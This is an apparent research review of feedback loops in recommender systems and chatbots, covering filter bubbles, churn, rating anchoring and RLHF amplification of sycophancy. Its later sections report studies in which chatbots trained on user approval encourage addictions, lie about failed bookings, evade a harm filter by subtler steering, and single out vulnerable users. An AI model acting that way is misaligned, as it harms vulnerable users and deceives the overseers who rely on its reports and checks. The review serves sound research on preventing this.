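In a degenerate feedback loop, a system's outputs shape the feedback that trains it in a way that makes an initial bias grow. The bias grows if the error in each round produces a larger error in the next, and shrinks if it produces a smaller one. Suppose ratings start one star too high. If each round of training halves the error, it falls to half a star, then a quarter, then an eighth, and soon becomes negligible. If each round instead multiplies the error by 1.2, it grows to 1.2 stars, then 1.44, then 1.73.

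A system's outputs can affect its later feedback in four ways. The system gets feedback only on what it shows. People's tastes can change with what they see. Dissatisfied users may leave and stop rating. Seeing a predicted rating can move a user's own rating towards it. Most of the research is about systems that recommend films, songs or news, but the first three effects can happen with any chatbot that learns from its users.

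### No feedback on what users never see

Suppose a chatbot can answer in style A, which pleases 60% of users, or style B, which pleases 70%. The developer tries each style on one user, and from then on the system always uses the style with the better record. There is an 18% chance (0.6 × 0.3) that A pleases its user and B doesn't. B's recorded success rate is then 0%, while A's can fall but never reach zero, because A already has one success. The system therefore never uses B again, and more ratings can't correct the mistake because they are all ratings of A.

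The total risk of getting stuck with A is higher. Both styles fail their first test 12% of the time. If the system then picks between them at random until one succeeds and uses that one from then on, it ends up with A in 46% of these cases. This brings the risk to 23.5%, not counting cases where the system gets stuck after both styles succeed at first.

More testing reduces the risk. If the developer tries B on ten users, B has a 15% chance of pleasing five or fewer, and the system may then stay with A, whose record settles at around 60%. With 100 users, B's record has only about a 1% chance of falling below 60%. Still, *Bandit Social Learning with Exploration Episodes* (2026) cites proofs that systems which always pick the option with the best record so far can fail with substantial probability, even after many initial samples. Having many options can also help. *Be Greedy in Multi-Armed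 Bandits* (2021) finds that such a system then gets some exploration "for free", presumably because it switches whenever an option performs poorly and needs to find only one of several good ones.

The mistake in this example comes from bad luck, not bias. Trying B again from time to time would eventually correct it, though some users would get the worse style. More testing wouldn't correct a bias, such as flattery that raises A's approval from 60% to 75%.

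### Tastes that change with exposure

People may come to like what they see often. Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues (2019), in *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, represent a user's interest in an item, such as a type of news story, by a number μ. In their simulations, the user clicks on the item with probability

P(click) = 1/(1 + exp(−μ))

A click raises the user's interest, μ, by a small amount δ, and seeing the item without clicking lowers it by δ. At μ = 0, interest is equally likely to rise or fall. At μ = 1, the user clicks 73% of the time, so interest rises by an average of 0.46δ each time the item appears. At μ = −1, it falls by the same average amount. Small differences in initial interest therefore tend to widen.

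Jiang and colleagues define two kinds of degeneracy. Interest is weakly degenerate if, with probability 1, it eventually moves further from its starting point than any limit one could name, even if it keeps coming back. It is strongly degenerate if the distance grows without limit and interest doesn't come back. They prove a theorem about each, for an item that the system shows again and again:

- Interest is weakly degenerate if there is some threshold at or above which it always has a chance of rising, and at or below which it always has a chance of falling. These chances must also change smoothly as interest changes.
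- Interest is strongly degenerate if, in addition, no single step exceeds a fixed size, very high interest rises on average, and very low interest falls on average. The average rise or fall must be at least some fixed amount per showing.

Weak degeneracy is a loose enough condition that it can include cases few people would worry about. In the simulations, δ was a random number between −0.01 and 0.01 for each item. If δ is negative, clicking reduces interest, as when someone tires of a song, and interest tends to return to the middle. Interest is still weakly degenerate in this case, because a long enough run of unlikely reactions can take it past any limit, but this could take longer than anyone will use the system. Jiang and colleagues write that interest in every item goes to infinity, but their second theorem supports this only for items with a positive δ.

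At each of 5,000 steps, the simulated system chose five of 100 items to show. Jiang and colleagues compared five ways of choosing, listed here from fastest to slowest at changing interests.

| Algorithm | Items it shows |
|---|---|
| Optimal Oracle | Those with the largest δ |
| Oracle | Those the user likes most at the moment, according to the true values of μ |
| Thompson sampling | Those that come out on top when the algorithm draws a plausible click rate for each item at random |
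| Upper confidence bound (UCB) | Those not yet shown, then those with the best click rate plus a bonus for rarely shown items |
| Random | Any five |

With every algorithm except Random, both the items shown and the user's strongest interests soon narrowed to five.

The Oracle, which is given the user's exact interests, changed them faster than the two algorithms that had to learn them from clicks. An accurate system shows people what they already like, so they click, and their interest grows further. It also keeps showing the same few items. Random shows each item once every 20 steps on average, while the Oracle can show the same five at every step. If δ were the same for all items and interests were already strong, the Oracle would change interests about 4.5 times as fast as Random, on the measure that Jiang and colleagues use.

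Exploration, which means deliberately showing items that don't currently rank best, can slow this down by spreading attention across more items. But a little exploration can speed it up. When Jiang and colleagues added a small amount of noise to the Oracle's ranking, interests changed faster. Without noise, the Oracle tends to keep showing the user's initial favourites, even if other items have a larger δ. Noise lets those items appear, and the resulting clicks can move them to the top. Adding more noise slowed the process again.

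A growing supply of new items also helped, because the system didn't have to keep repeating the old ones. Even a supply that grew more and more slowly was enough to stop or nearly stop the process with Random and UCB. Thompson sampling needed new items at a steady rate, and the two oracles kept pushing interests outwards at every rate tested.

Real users' interests also fluctuate for reasons unrelated to the system. Khritankov and Pilkevich (2021), in *Existence Conditions for Hidden Feedback Loops in Online Recommender Systems*, extended the model to include this. Random fluctuations that average out to zero slowed the loop but didn't stop it. Occasional resets, in which the user loses interest and starts afresh, limited it. In their formula, a 1% chance of a complete reset at each step keeps expected interest below about 0.5, which corresponds to a 62% chance of a click.

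### Do real users end up in filter bubbles?

A filter bubble is a narrow selection of content that a system keeps showing to a user. Simulations easily produce such bubbles, but sometimes because of their assumptions. *Echo Chambers in Collaborative Filtering Based Recommendation Systems* (Noordeh, Levin and colleagues, 2020) simulated users of MovieLens, a film-rating site, and retrained the recommender after each round. After ten rounds, the average distance between recommended films, based on descriptive tags such as "futuristic", had fallen from 6.75 to 6.30. But the simulated users watched everything the system recommended and gave exactly the ratings it predicted. They could never dislike a film that the system predicted they would enjoy, so their ratings could not correct its mistakes.

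Evidence from real users is mixed, as Jiang and colleagues acknowledge in their review. Nguyen and colleagues found that the films MovieLens recommended to users, and the films those users watched, became less diverse over time. Flaxman, Goel and Rao linked online services to greater political polarisation, but also to more exposure to opposing views. Three studies of online news found evidence against filter bubbles. On Facebook, Bakshy, Messing and Adamic found that people's own choices did more than the algorithm to create echo chambers. These studies date from 2014 to 2018 and are about films and news, so they provide little evidence about chatbots.

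### When dissatisfied users leave

Suppose a chatbot has 500 users who like long answers and rate 90% of replies positively, and 500 who like short answers and rate 40% positively. If everyone rates equally often, 65% of ratings are positive. If half of the second group leaves, the figure rises to 73%, although no answer has improved. Training on the new ratings then favours long answers more, and may drive away more of the users who like short ones.

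Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, describe this with a simple equation for each group:

users next round = users now × share who stay + new users

The share of a group's users who stay falls as the system's error for that group rises. In an example from the paper, one group wants answers at −1 and the other at +1 on some scale, such as length. The system picks the single point that minimises the average squared error, and a share exp(−error) of each group stays. If the groups are equal in size, the system picks 0, so each group has an error of 1 and 37% of each stays.

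This balance is unstable. If one group becomes slightly larger, the system moves towards it, so more of that group stays and more of the other leaves. New users arrive equally from both groups, which pulls the system back towards balance, but not strongly enough. A small imbalance grows by about 10% each round (a factor of 3/e) until the system serves only one group. But the balance would hold if users were twice as sensitive to errors. So many would leave each round that most users would be new, and the imbalance would shrink by about a third.

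Hashimoto and colleagues also simulated a classifier that initially worked equally well for two groups of the same size. Random differences in accuracy gave one group a slight advantage, and after 500 rounds almost no data came from the other group.

Hashimoto and colleagues asked 1,000 crowdworkers to copy out tweets using an autocomplete system. The tweets were in either African-American or Standard-American English, and the systems had learned from different mixtures of the two. Participants then rated their satisfaction and said whether they would keep using the system, and the researchers used these answers to simulate what would happen over many rounds. They also tested a remedy, distributionally robust optimisation, which gives extra weight to the examples with the largest errors and doesn't require the developer to know who belongs to which group. In the simulation, the remedy raised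 median satisfaction with African-American English from 3.7 to 4.0 out of five, and the share who would stay from 70% to 85%. Satisfaction with Standard-American English fell only slightly.

Nobody left in this study, and people who say they would stop using a system may keep using it. The remedy also has a weakness for user feedback, because large errors can come from a neglected minority or from careless or malicious raters. Giving those errors extra weight would let a few such raters influence the system more.

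### Predictions that pull ratings towards them

Streaming services and shops often show a predicted or average rating before the user gives their own. *Recommender systems, ground truth, and preference pollution* (Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues, 2022) reviews experiments in which researchers secretly raised or lowered the displayed prediction. A change of one star moved people's own ratings by about 0.35 stars in the same direction. This happened with films, television shows, songs and jokes, even when people rated them immediately after watching or listening.

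The effect extends beyond ratings to how much people will pay. When participants could name their own price for a song, raising its predicted rating by one star increased the amount they were willing to pay by almost 20%, even if they had just heard a sample. Other users' average ratings had a similar effect to personal predictions.

The researchers tried seven ways of displaying the prediction. Graphics caused less bias than numbers, but no design removed it completely. Lists of recommended items without ratings had no detectable effect, so a developer could avoid the problem by recommending items without predicting how much people will like them.

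Adomavicius and colleagues leave open whether this bias builds up over time or corrects itself. If the 0.35 figure holds in every round and the system learns only from the latest ratings, a prediction that is one star too high leads to ratings that are 0.35 stars too high. The next prediction repeats that error and leads to ratings that are about 0.12 stars too high. The error therefore fades on its own, though more slowly if the system also learns from older ratings.

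Chatbots rarely show users a predicted rating, so this matters less for them. But praise for the model may have a similar effect, as with the inflated descriptions that Morabito and colleagues tested.

### How repeated training multiplies a habit

Language models can amplify a bias even if nobody's tastes change and nobody leaves. Suppose a share *p* of the reference model's answers are flattering, and the reward model gives them *d* more points than equally good plain answers. Training chooses a new share *q* that earns as much reward as possible without straying too far from the reference model. With β for the strength of the penalty, it maximises

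*qd* − β × [*q* ln(*q*/*p*) + (1 − *q*) ln((1 − *q*)/(1 − *p*))]

The first term is the extra reward from flattery. The expression in square brackets, called the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures the distance from the reference model and is zero when *q* = *p*. At the best value of *q*, a little more flattery would add exactly as much penalty as reward:

*d* = β × [ln(*q*/(1 − *q*)) − ln(*p*/(1 − *p*))]

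Rearranging this gives

*q*/(1 − *q*) = *p*/(1 − *p*) × exp(*d*/β)

Each round of training therefore multiplies the odds of a flattering answer by exp(*d*/β). If people choose the more flattering of two equally good answers 60% of the time, *d* is about 0.4. With a penalty of β = 0.8, *d*/β is then about 0.5, and the odds rise by a factor of 1.65. The effect of later rounds depends on whether the developer keeps the original reference model or replaces it with the newly trained one.

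| Rounds of training | New reference each round | Fixed reference |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10% |
| 1 | 15% | 15% |
| 3 | 33% | 15% |
| 5 | 58% | 15% |
| 10 | 94% | 15% |

With a fixed reference and an unchanged reward, every round has the same solution, so the model stops changing after the first. If the reference moves, the penalty applies only to the latest step, not the total distance from the original model. Five rounds then have the same effect as one round with a fifth of the penalty. But a fixed reference doesn't protect against changes in the reward. If users come to like flattery more and *d* doubles, the share rises from 15% to 23%.

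### When does training amplify sycophancy?

Flattering answers don't all get the same reward, so the general condition is more complicated. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) derives it for prompts in which the user holds a false belief. Training increases agreement exactly when the average of exp(reward/β) is higher for answers that agree with the user than for answers that correct them. If the penalty is strong, this amounts to comparing the average rewards.

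If the penalty is weak, a few very high rewards can determine which answers become more common. Suppose every correcting answer gets a reward of 0.5, while 90% of agreeing answers get 0 and 10% get 3. Agreeing answers have a lower average reward, 0.3. With a strong penalty (β = 10), training makes them slightly less common. With a weak one (β = 1), training multiplies their odds by about 1.8, because it concentrates on the few that score 3. A developer who checked only the average rewards would expect those odds to fall.

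Shapira and colleagues trace the rewards back to people's choices. In the Bradley-Terry model, agreement gets a higher average reward than correction if the average log-odds of choosing an agreeing answer over a correcting one are positive. People can prefer agreement in most pairs without meeting this condition, because a few strong preferences for correction can outweigh many slight preferences for agreement.

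To see how often reward models favor agreement with a user's mistake, researchers took many factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer or challenged a reply. They generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers to each and scored them with publicly available reward models. Agreeing answers scored higher on average for roughly 30–40% of the prompts. Picking the highest-scoring answer from larger sets made sycophancy more common on those prompts and less common on the others. The researchers had told the model whether to agree or correct, though, and answers written without such instructions may score differently.

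Shapira and colleagues suggest subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever an answer agrees with a false belief. The smallest penalty that prevents an increase in such agreement is β times the logarithm of the ratio between the two averages. If all agreeing answers get the same unearned bonus *d*, this penalty equals *d*. To apply it, the developer must detect both false beliefs and agreement with them, and a model can learn to exploit a detector's mistakes. They didn't test the penalty in training.

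They also conjecture, again without testing it, that training produces more sycophancy if people rate answers to their own prompts, because people who hold a misconception will favour answers that repeat it. This would fit the finding that Arena voters, who usually judge replies to their own messages, prefer agreement with invalid moral claims more strongly than paid annotators do.

### Copying alone rarely amplifies a habit

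*Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* (Roe, Sanderson and colleagues, 2026) tested whether traits grow stronger when models repeatedly learn from their own outputs. The researchers gave small models a trait, such as superstitious optimism or a mystical, effusive tone, and trained each generation on text from the one before. When the new model only learned to imitate this text, the trait usually stayed the same or faded. Among 270 runs in which models learned from documents written by their predecessors, only 12 showed amplification, defined as a rise of at least 15 points on a 100-point scale. When a trait grew in this kind of training, the text generally became less coherent.

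The result was different when training included a preference. Roe and colleagues used direct preference optimisation, which learns from pairs of preferred and rejected answers without a separate reward model. In the main set-up, they treated the latest model's answers as preferred and the original model's as rejected. Both traits grew, in some runs to an extreme, when each round started from the latest model and used it as the reference model, but they mostly didn't grow when each round restarted from the original model. In the one configuration where a trait grew after restarting, the growth stopped after the second round.

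This is close to what the formula predicts, but restarting changed both the starting point and the reference, so the experiment can't show which of them mattered. The preference for newer answers was also built in rather than taken from users, who might eventually tire of a model that describes everything as good luck.

A small bias can grow when users choose which outputs go into the next training set. Suppose 10% of a model's drafts are flattering. The model writes two drafts each time, and when only one is flattering, people pick it 60% of the time. If the developer trains each new model only on the drafts people picked, the flattering share rises to 22% after five rounds, 43% after ten and 85% after 20. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (2024) proves a general version of this result, in which the average reward rises each round and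 its variance shrinks toward zero, so the outputs end up equally pleasing.

Mixing in data from elsewhere can stop this growth. If half of each training set comes from a fixed collection in which 10% of answers are flattering, the share of flattering answers in the example settles at about 12%.

In *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*, Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026) assume that people's tastes also change, drifting towards whatever the system produces. If the system trains only on outputs that users chose, it can end up producing a single kind of output that users have come to prefer. Any kind of output can become the only one if it starts with a large enough advantage, which Wei and colleagues call "winner lock-in". With enough outside data, the system instead settles at the same mixture of outputs wherever it starts.

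It is unclear how much outside data a loop needs to settle on a single outcome. If people choose an output that perfectly matches their taste over its exact opposite 88% of the time, Wei and colleagues' sensitivity bound guarantees a single outcome only when user-chosen outputs make up less than 1% of the training data. The bound covers the worst case, so a loop may settle with far less outside data, as the earlier example did with half when tastes were fixed.

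### When does a loop settle?

The pull of displayed ratings fades because each star on the screen moves ratings by less than one star. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, give a more general condition. They call a prediction performative if acting on it changes the outcome. A bank that predicts a high risk of default, for example, may charge more interest and so make default more likely. If the developer keeps retraining the model on the data that the previous version produced, it converges to a single stable model when

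ε < γ/*L*

Here ε measures how much the data change when the model changes, and γ measures how sharply the prediction error curves upwards around its minimum. *L* measures how quickly the slope of the error can change when the model or the data change. Each round multiplies the distance from the stable model by at most ε*L*/γ. When the model predicts a single rating and the error is squared, γ and *L* are both 2, so the condition is ε < 1, which displayed ratings easily meet with ε = 0.35.

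Retraining may never settle if the data change too abruptly in response to predictions. Suppose drivers avoid a road when the predicted chance of a traffic jam is 50% or more, which prevents the jam, and otherwise all take it and cause one. A model retrained each day on only the latest day's data would alternate forever between predicting a jam and predicting no jam, because no prediction is stable once drivers respond to it.

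Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, show that a random mixture of models can be stable even then. They use no-regret algorithms, whose average error eventually becomes no worse than that of the best single model chosen in hindsight. If the system picks at random among the models such an algorithm has produced, no single model would do better on the resulting data by more than a margin that shrinks over time. This holds however people respond to the predictions. In the traffic example, a model trained on all past days instead of only the latest would predict a chance close to 50%. The standard guarantees for these algorithms require a convex error function (roughly, one shaped like a bowl). Large neural networks don't have one, so the result doesn't directly show that a chatbot's training will settle.

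A stable model can also be wrong. Suppose a film deserves 3.5 stars, and viewers add half a star out of leniency as well as 0.35 stars for every star by which the displayed prediction is too high. The error *e* then settles where

*e* = 0.5 + 0.35*e*

which gives about 0.77 stars. The system predicts 4.27, viewers give 4.27 on average, and retraining changes nothing. To the developer, the predictions look perfect.

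## What happens in experiments that train a chatbot on user approval?

A chatbot trained on user approval may learn to win it in ways that harm the user. Williams, Carroll and colleagues tested this in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024) by training small chatbots on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by another language model. They call a user gameable if a chatbot can win that user's approval by harmful means, such as lying or encouraging an addiction. Winning approval this way is feedback gaming, a form of reward hacking, in which a system raises its measured reward without doing what the reward was meant to measure.

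### The training loop

Each round of training has four steps:

1. The chatbot replies to opening messages from simulated users. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote about 130,000 different openings, and no run used the same one twice.
2. A second model, usually Llama-3-8B, takes the user's point of view and rates the chatbot's replies from 1 to 10.
3. The best-rated sixteenth of conversations count as thumbs-up and the worst-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down. Out of 160 conversations, that is ten of each.
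4. The chatbot learns from these examples, and the next round starts with the updated version.

The fourth step uses KTO, short for Kahneman-Tversky optimisation. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, designed it for feedback that doesn't come in pairs, such as a thumbs-up. KTO borrows an idea from the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, that people judge an outcome as a gain or a loss relative to some reference point. For each rated answer, it calculates

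*r* = ln(probability under the new model / probability under the reference model)

and then a score:

- liked answer: 1/(1 + exp(−β(*r* − *z*)))
- disliked answer: 1/(1 + exp(−β(*z* − *r*)))

Here *z* is the reference point, an estimate of how far the new model has moved from the reference model overall, and β sets how quickly the score levels off. Training adjusts the model to raise the scores. If the new model starts as a copy of the reference model, *r* and *z* are zero and every answer scores 0.5. With β = 0.1, once *r* has reached 10 and *z* has reached 2, a liked answer scores 0.69 and a disliked one scores 0.31. Training raises the disliked answer's score by making that answer less likely.

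The reference point, *z*, stops the model from raising its scores by changing all its answers in the same way. Such a change raises *z* along with the score, *r*, so the model has to learn what distinguishes the liked answers. The levelling off also means that answers with extreme scores hardly affect training. That helps when someone clicked the wrong button, but it can also prevent the model from learning from correct feedback that is difficult to learn.

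Ethayarajh and colleagues found that KTO did as well as or better than direct preference optimisation, which needs pairs of responses, in models with 1 to 30 billion parameters. For one 7-billion-parameter model, this held even after they discarded 90% of the good examples and gave more weight to the remaining ones. A method that tolerates this imbalance suits user feedback, where one kind of signal is often much scarcer than the other.

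### What the chatbot learned in four settings

| Setting | What won approval | What the chatbot learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | Support for a harmful habit, such as gambling or drug use | To encourage the habit |
| Booking | Any reply that didn't mention an error, although the booking tool always failed | To lie that it had made the booking, to talk the user out of it, or to carry on as if nothing had gone wrong |
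| Advice on risky actions | Persuading users to take the risk, because they then had a good experience and rated later messages higher | To leave out the dangers, so that more users went ahead |
| Politics | Agreement with the user's views | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

In one therapy conversation, a pharmacist with a lottery addiction wondered about taking medication from work and selling it to pay for tickets. The trained chatbot called the plan "clever" and explained how to avoid getting caught.

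The main chatbot, also a Llama-3-8B model, had already gone through safety training and rarely behaved badly at the start, except in some of its advice on risky actions. Harmful replies still appeared within a few rounds. Training Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters gave similar results.

### Finding the 2%

At first, every simulated user was gameable. This was especially unrealistic for therapy, because many people with an addiction would rather hear a difficult truth than an excuse. Williams and colleagues therefore added users who rewarded responsible advice. The chatbot saw a short profile of each user, as if from its memory of earlier chats. These profiles described gameable users as gullible or dependent on the chatbot, and the other users as independent.

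Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the chatbot learned to encourage those users' harmful habits while still giving everyone else appropriate advice. It treated gameable users about as badly as when they made up a much larger share of users.

A made-up example shows why this earns higher ratings. Suppose gameable users rate encouragement 9 and caution 4, while other users rate encouragement 3 and caution 8.

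| Chatbot's behaviour | Gameable users (2%) | Other users (98%) | Average rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cautious | 4 | 8 | 7.92 |
| Always encouraging | 9 | 3 | 3.12 |
| Encouraging only to gameable users | 9 | 8 | 8.02 |

The average rises by only 0.1, but the effect on training can be larger. About three of every 160 conversations are with gameable users. If the developer ranks all 160 together and the chatbot is always cautious, those three will probably be among the ten lowest-rated, and so make up nearly a third of the thumbs-down examples. The other users can't offset their ratings either, because the profiles let the chatbot learn a different response for each group.

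The online post *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, which shares its title with the paper, argues that the number of gameable examples matters more than their share of the training data. A language model can talk about Paris, for example, even if Paris makes up far less than 5% of its training text. A small number of users can also influence a model's training on purpose. *LLM Hypnosis* (2025) reports that a small amount of malicious feedback was enough to spread false information through a model's answers.

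The chatbot still has to recognise which users are gameable. With the ratings in the table, encouragement raises the expected rating only if the user is more likely than not to be gameable. If 2% of users are gameable, a clue has to be at least 49 times as common among them as among other users to make a user who shows it worth encouraging for the rating. The user profiles in the experiment contained very clear clues.

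Williams and colleagues also tried other clues, with a population in which half the users were gameable. In one version the profiles differed only in the user's favourite colour, and the chatbot learned to encourage users who liked red, faster than it had learned to target gullible ones. In another, both groups started with identical messages and the chatbot had to tell them apart as they talked. It then gave harmful replies in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of those with others. These results show that the clue needn't be related to gullibility. But a much weaker clue is enough when half the users are gameable, so the results don't show that a chatbot could find 2% of users from vague hints.

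### Why standard tests barely changed

The researchers gave the trained models two tests of sycophancy and one of toxicity. The sycophancy tests checked whether a model changed its answer to a quiz question when the user suggested one, and whether it praised a poem or an argument more when the user liked it. The toxicity test had the model complete unfinished sentences. Scores often changed little even when every user in training was gameable. When only 2% of therapy users were gameable, the scores were no different from the original model's.

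One reason is that the test questions contained no profiles of gullible users, so they did not trigger the harmful behaviour. Averages would also hide most of it. If a chatbot gives harmful replies to 80% of gullible users and 1% of others, and 2% of users are gullible, its overall rate is only 2.6%. The tests also measured a different behaviour, agreeing with users about quiz answers, which is not much like encouraging someone to gamble. The harmful behaviour could still spread to new situations, as when a model trained only on risky advice also lied about bookings.

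Asking a model to explain its reasoning didn't reliably expose the problem either. When Williams and colleagues had the therapy model write down its reasons before replying, it sometimes openly described a plan to manipulate the user, but it usually claimed that the harmful advice was good for them. In one test, according to the profile, thousands of doctors were certain methamphetamine would kill the user, and the model wrote that "the doctors are wrong, and I am right". Training had never directly rewarded these written reasons.

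### Two attempts to prevent it

The first remedy was to add examples from HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF, two datasets of judgements about helpful and harmless answers, to the training data. Harm fell only slightly, even when these examples made up to 75% of the data. In therapy conversations, the mixture improved the model's test scores without making it much safer for gameable users. This may be because the safety examples didn't include those users' profiles, so the model could learn from both kinds of data without conflict.

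The second remedy used GPT-4o-mini as a filter to read the conversations and remove harmful ones before the chatbot could learn from them. Williams and colleagues tried versions of the filter with a simple instruction, a longer set of principles and a five-point harm scale with a strict limit. They also tried using the harmful conversations as thumbs-down examples instead of discarding them. Filtering often helped, but no version worked best everywhere, and the chatbots still learned harmful behaviour.

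In therapy talk and politics, the filter caught most harmful conversations, but the chatbot became harmful anyway. The researchers think it extrapolated from milder examples. Suppose the filter allows "you know yourself best" but blocks "go ahead and gamble". If gameable users consistently rate the first reply above "have you thought about stopping?", training still pushes the chatbot towards encouragement, and it may go further than any example it learned from. By the end of training in therapy talk, the filter was rejecting nearly every conversation. A developer could use the same filter to block replies before users see them, but it would have blocked almost all of this chatbot's replies.

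In the booking setting, the filter's input showed that the tool had failed, and its instructions classed hiding an error from the user as deception. The filter stopped the lies about successful bookings, but the chatbot then learned to discourage people from booking at all. It told someone who wanted tickets for an international film festival that reading subtitles for several films could be tiring, and suggested starting with a shorter film. This let it avoid reporting the error without making a false claim that the filter would catch. In *Targeted Manipulation & Deception*, a talk about the study, Carroll compares the process to whack-a-mole, because blocking one form of manipulation leaves the incentive for others in place.

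### How much depends on the set-up?

Williams and colleagues designed the simulated feedback to be exploitable. They concede that it is unrealistic for a booking tool to always fail or for risky actions to reliably turn out well. They wanted to show that manipulation can emerge, not to estimate how often it does, and they argue that it can emerge even if only a small minority of real users resemble the simulated ones. People may reward agreement, rate a reply before its consequences appear, or miss something the chatbot did out of sight.

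This reply is stronger for the booking result than for the therapy result. Users can't penalise a lie they haven't discovered, so a chatbot could win approval by lying to almost any user when a tool fails without the user seeing it. The therapy result also requires that vulnerable users reward harmful encouragement fairly consistently and that the chatbot can recognise those users.

Real feedback is also much scarcer. The simulation could rate every conversation, while the developers whom Nam and colleagues studied rated 0.6% of turns. At that rate, a million replies would bring 6,000 ratings. If gameable users made up 2% of raters, they would give 120 of those ratings, spread over every subject people ask about. A large service has far more than a million replies to learn from, but mixing user ratings with other training signals would also dilute them.

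The experiments used small models from 2024 and conversations of only one or two turns. The researchers tried up to ten turns, but training became unstable and harm didn't increase much further. They expect better training methods to make feedback gaming more effective, because the incentive comes from the feedback and not from KTO. An earlier method that learned only from the best conversations gave similar results, though more slowly and less reliably. Still, a model may not find the behaviour that exploits the incentive, particularly if its safety training is stronger.

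### Do larger models resist?

Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026) report in *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* that the outcome depends on the setting. They adapted three of the four settings, leaving out booking, and trained 11 models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. Half of the simulated users were gameable. Instead of KTO, they used GRPO, which has the model write several replies to the same message and makes the better-rated ones more likely. They then measured how much more harmful the replies to gameable users were than replies to others.

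In therapy conversations, larger models had a smaller gap (the rank correlation between size and harm was −0.84, on a scale from −1 to 1). For risky advice and politics, they had a larger gap, with correlations of 0.81 and 0.72. The exact figures are uncertain because there were only 11 models, but the reversal is large.

To explain this, Eshuijs and colleagues gradually made the advice setting more like therapy. In the original version, the chatbot had no special role and had to infer from a message's style whether the user wanted validation. Telling the chatbot that it was a therapist was enough to remove the link between model size and harm. When the researchers also described the user's vulnerability openly and removed the differences in writing style, larger models became the safer ones, much as in therapy talk. Larger models seem better both at acting on an explicit warning and at exploiting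 a subtle hint.

In therapy conversations, two 7-billion-parameter models without safety training became about as harmful as the smallest chat models, so size alone didn't protect users. Most of the seven safety tests that Eshuijs and colleagues examined predicted harm after training poorly. A sycophancy test predicted it well for risky advice but not for therapy. The models' behaviour before training was also a poor guide to later harm, since some that began with no gap developed a large one.

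Williams and colleagues, by contrast, had found that therapy training made even their largest model more harmful. The training method may explain part of the difference. If one reply in 100 is harmful, there is an 80% chance that at least one will turn up among 160 conversations, and a high rating will then make it a training example. The later study used GRPO to compare five replies at a time, and a group of five has only a 5% chance of containing a harmful one. But the two studies also used different models and mixes of users. The later study's models were no newer, since all 11 date from 2024 or before.

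### What happened when real people used the trained models

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, trained a shopping assistant on simulated ratings and then tested it on 200 people. The assistant could see each product's features, but the shopper couldn't. The researchers trained two versions, both starting from Llama-3-8B. One learned from ratings given straight after the conversation, and the other from ratings given after the simulated shopper had found out whether the purchase met their needs, a method called hindsight simulation.

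Each participant had a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution, and asked one of the assistants about three products. They rated the assistant, learned whether anything they had bought met the requirement, and then rated the assistant again. Buyers could then return the product.

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome (1–5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
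| Rating after the outcome (1–5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Benefit to the shopper (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The benefit score is −1 for buying a product that doesn't meet the requirement and 0 for buying nothing. A suitable product scores up to 1, depending on how its price compares with the cheapest suitable product's. On average, a shopper who bought nothing would therefore have done better than one who used the assistant trained on immediate ratings. In one example from a related model, such an assistant claimed that two products had 8K resolution when neither did.

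People rated the two assistants almost equally before they knew the outcome, so a developer relying on immediate ratings would have had no warning. This supports the claim that real users approve of deception they can't see. However, participants chose from a few set questions, received prewritten answers, and weren't shopping for themselves. People spending their own money might check more carefully. The experiment also didn't involve vulnerable users or show that an assistant can single them out.

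### Adapting to a user's politics

A chatbot can also adapt to groups of users who aren't unusually vulnerable. Törnberg, Heseltine and colleagues (2026), in *Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback*, trained two copies of each of three models on simulated feedback based on American opinion surveys. One copy's audience was 90% Democrats and 10% Republicans, and the other's was the reverse. On new questions that divide the parties, the two copies of Qwen2.5-1.5B chose different answers 41% of the time, compared with 21% for GPT-OSS-20B and 12% for Mistral-7B.

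Some of these differences may be random, because the researchers didn't train two copies on the same audience for comparison. But in all five runs with each model, the copy with the mostly Democratic audience gave answers that were more popular with Democrats on average. The 90/10 split was a stress test, not an estimate of any real chatbot's audience.

Törnberg and colleagues nearly eliminated the divergence by pooling feedback from both audiences. In a single set of runs with a very small model, the copies disagreed on 32% of questions when trained on separate feedback and 4% when trained on fully pooled feedback. However, pooling may not stop a model from telling each user what they want to hear. When the researchers trained each model on a balanced mixture of feedback that named the user's party, Mistral-7B gave Democrats and Republicans different answers to 19–24% of new questions, while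 Qwen did so for only 3–4%. Each model was trained only once this way, so it isn't clear why they differed so much.

### What is known only from simulation

All four studies used simulated users to produce the ratings or preferences for training. The evidence that a chatbot learns to target a small minority, and that filtering can replace lies with subtler steering, comes entirely from such experiments. Liang and colleagues show that real people can approve of a misleading assistant, but those people's ratings didn't train it.

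Data from real conversations gives some idea of how many people might be at risk. *Who's in Charge?* found signs of severe vulnerability, such as several personal crises at once, in about one in 300 conversations with Claude. That is well below 2%, but still more than 3,000 in every million conversations. The share of gameable users could be smaller, because not everyone in a crisis rewards harmful advice, or larger, because people who aren't in a crisis may reward flattery or a lie they can't detect.

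Williams and colleagues also mention reports of companion chatbots that encouraged vulnerable people to harm themselves or others. The best-known cases at the time involved some of the few platforms known to train on user feedback. This fits their results, but it is weak evidence that the training caused the behavior. Lonely or distressed people may be especially likely to use companion apps, and a chatbot can give dangerous encouragement without having learned it from ratings.

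## What happened when user approval decided which model to release?

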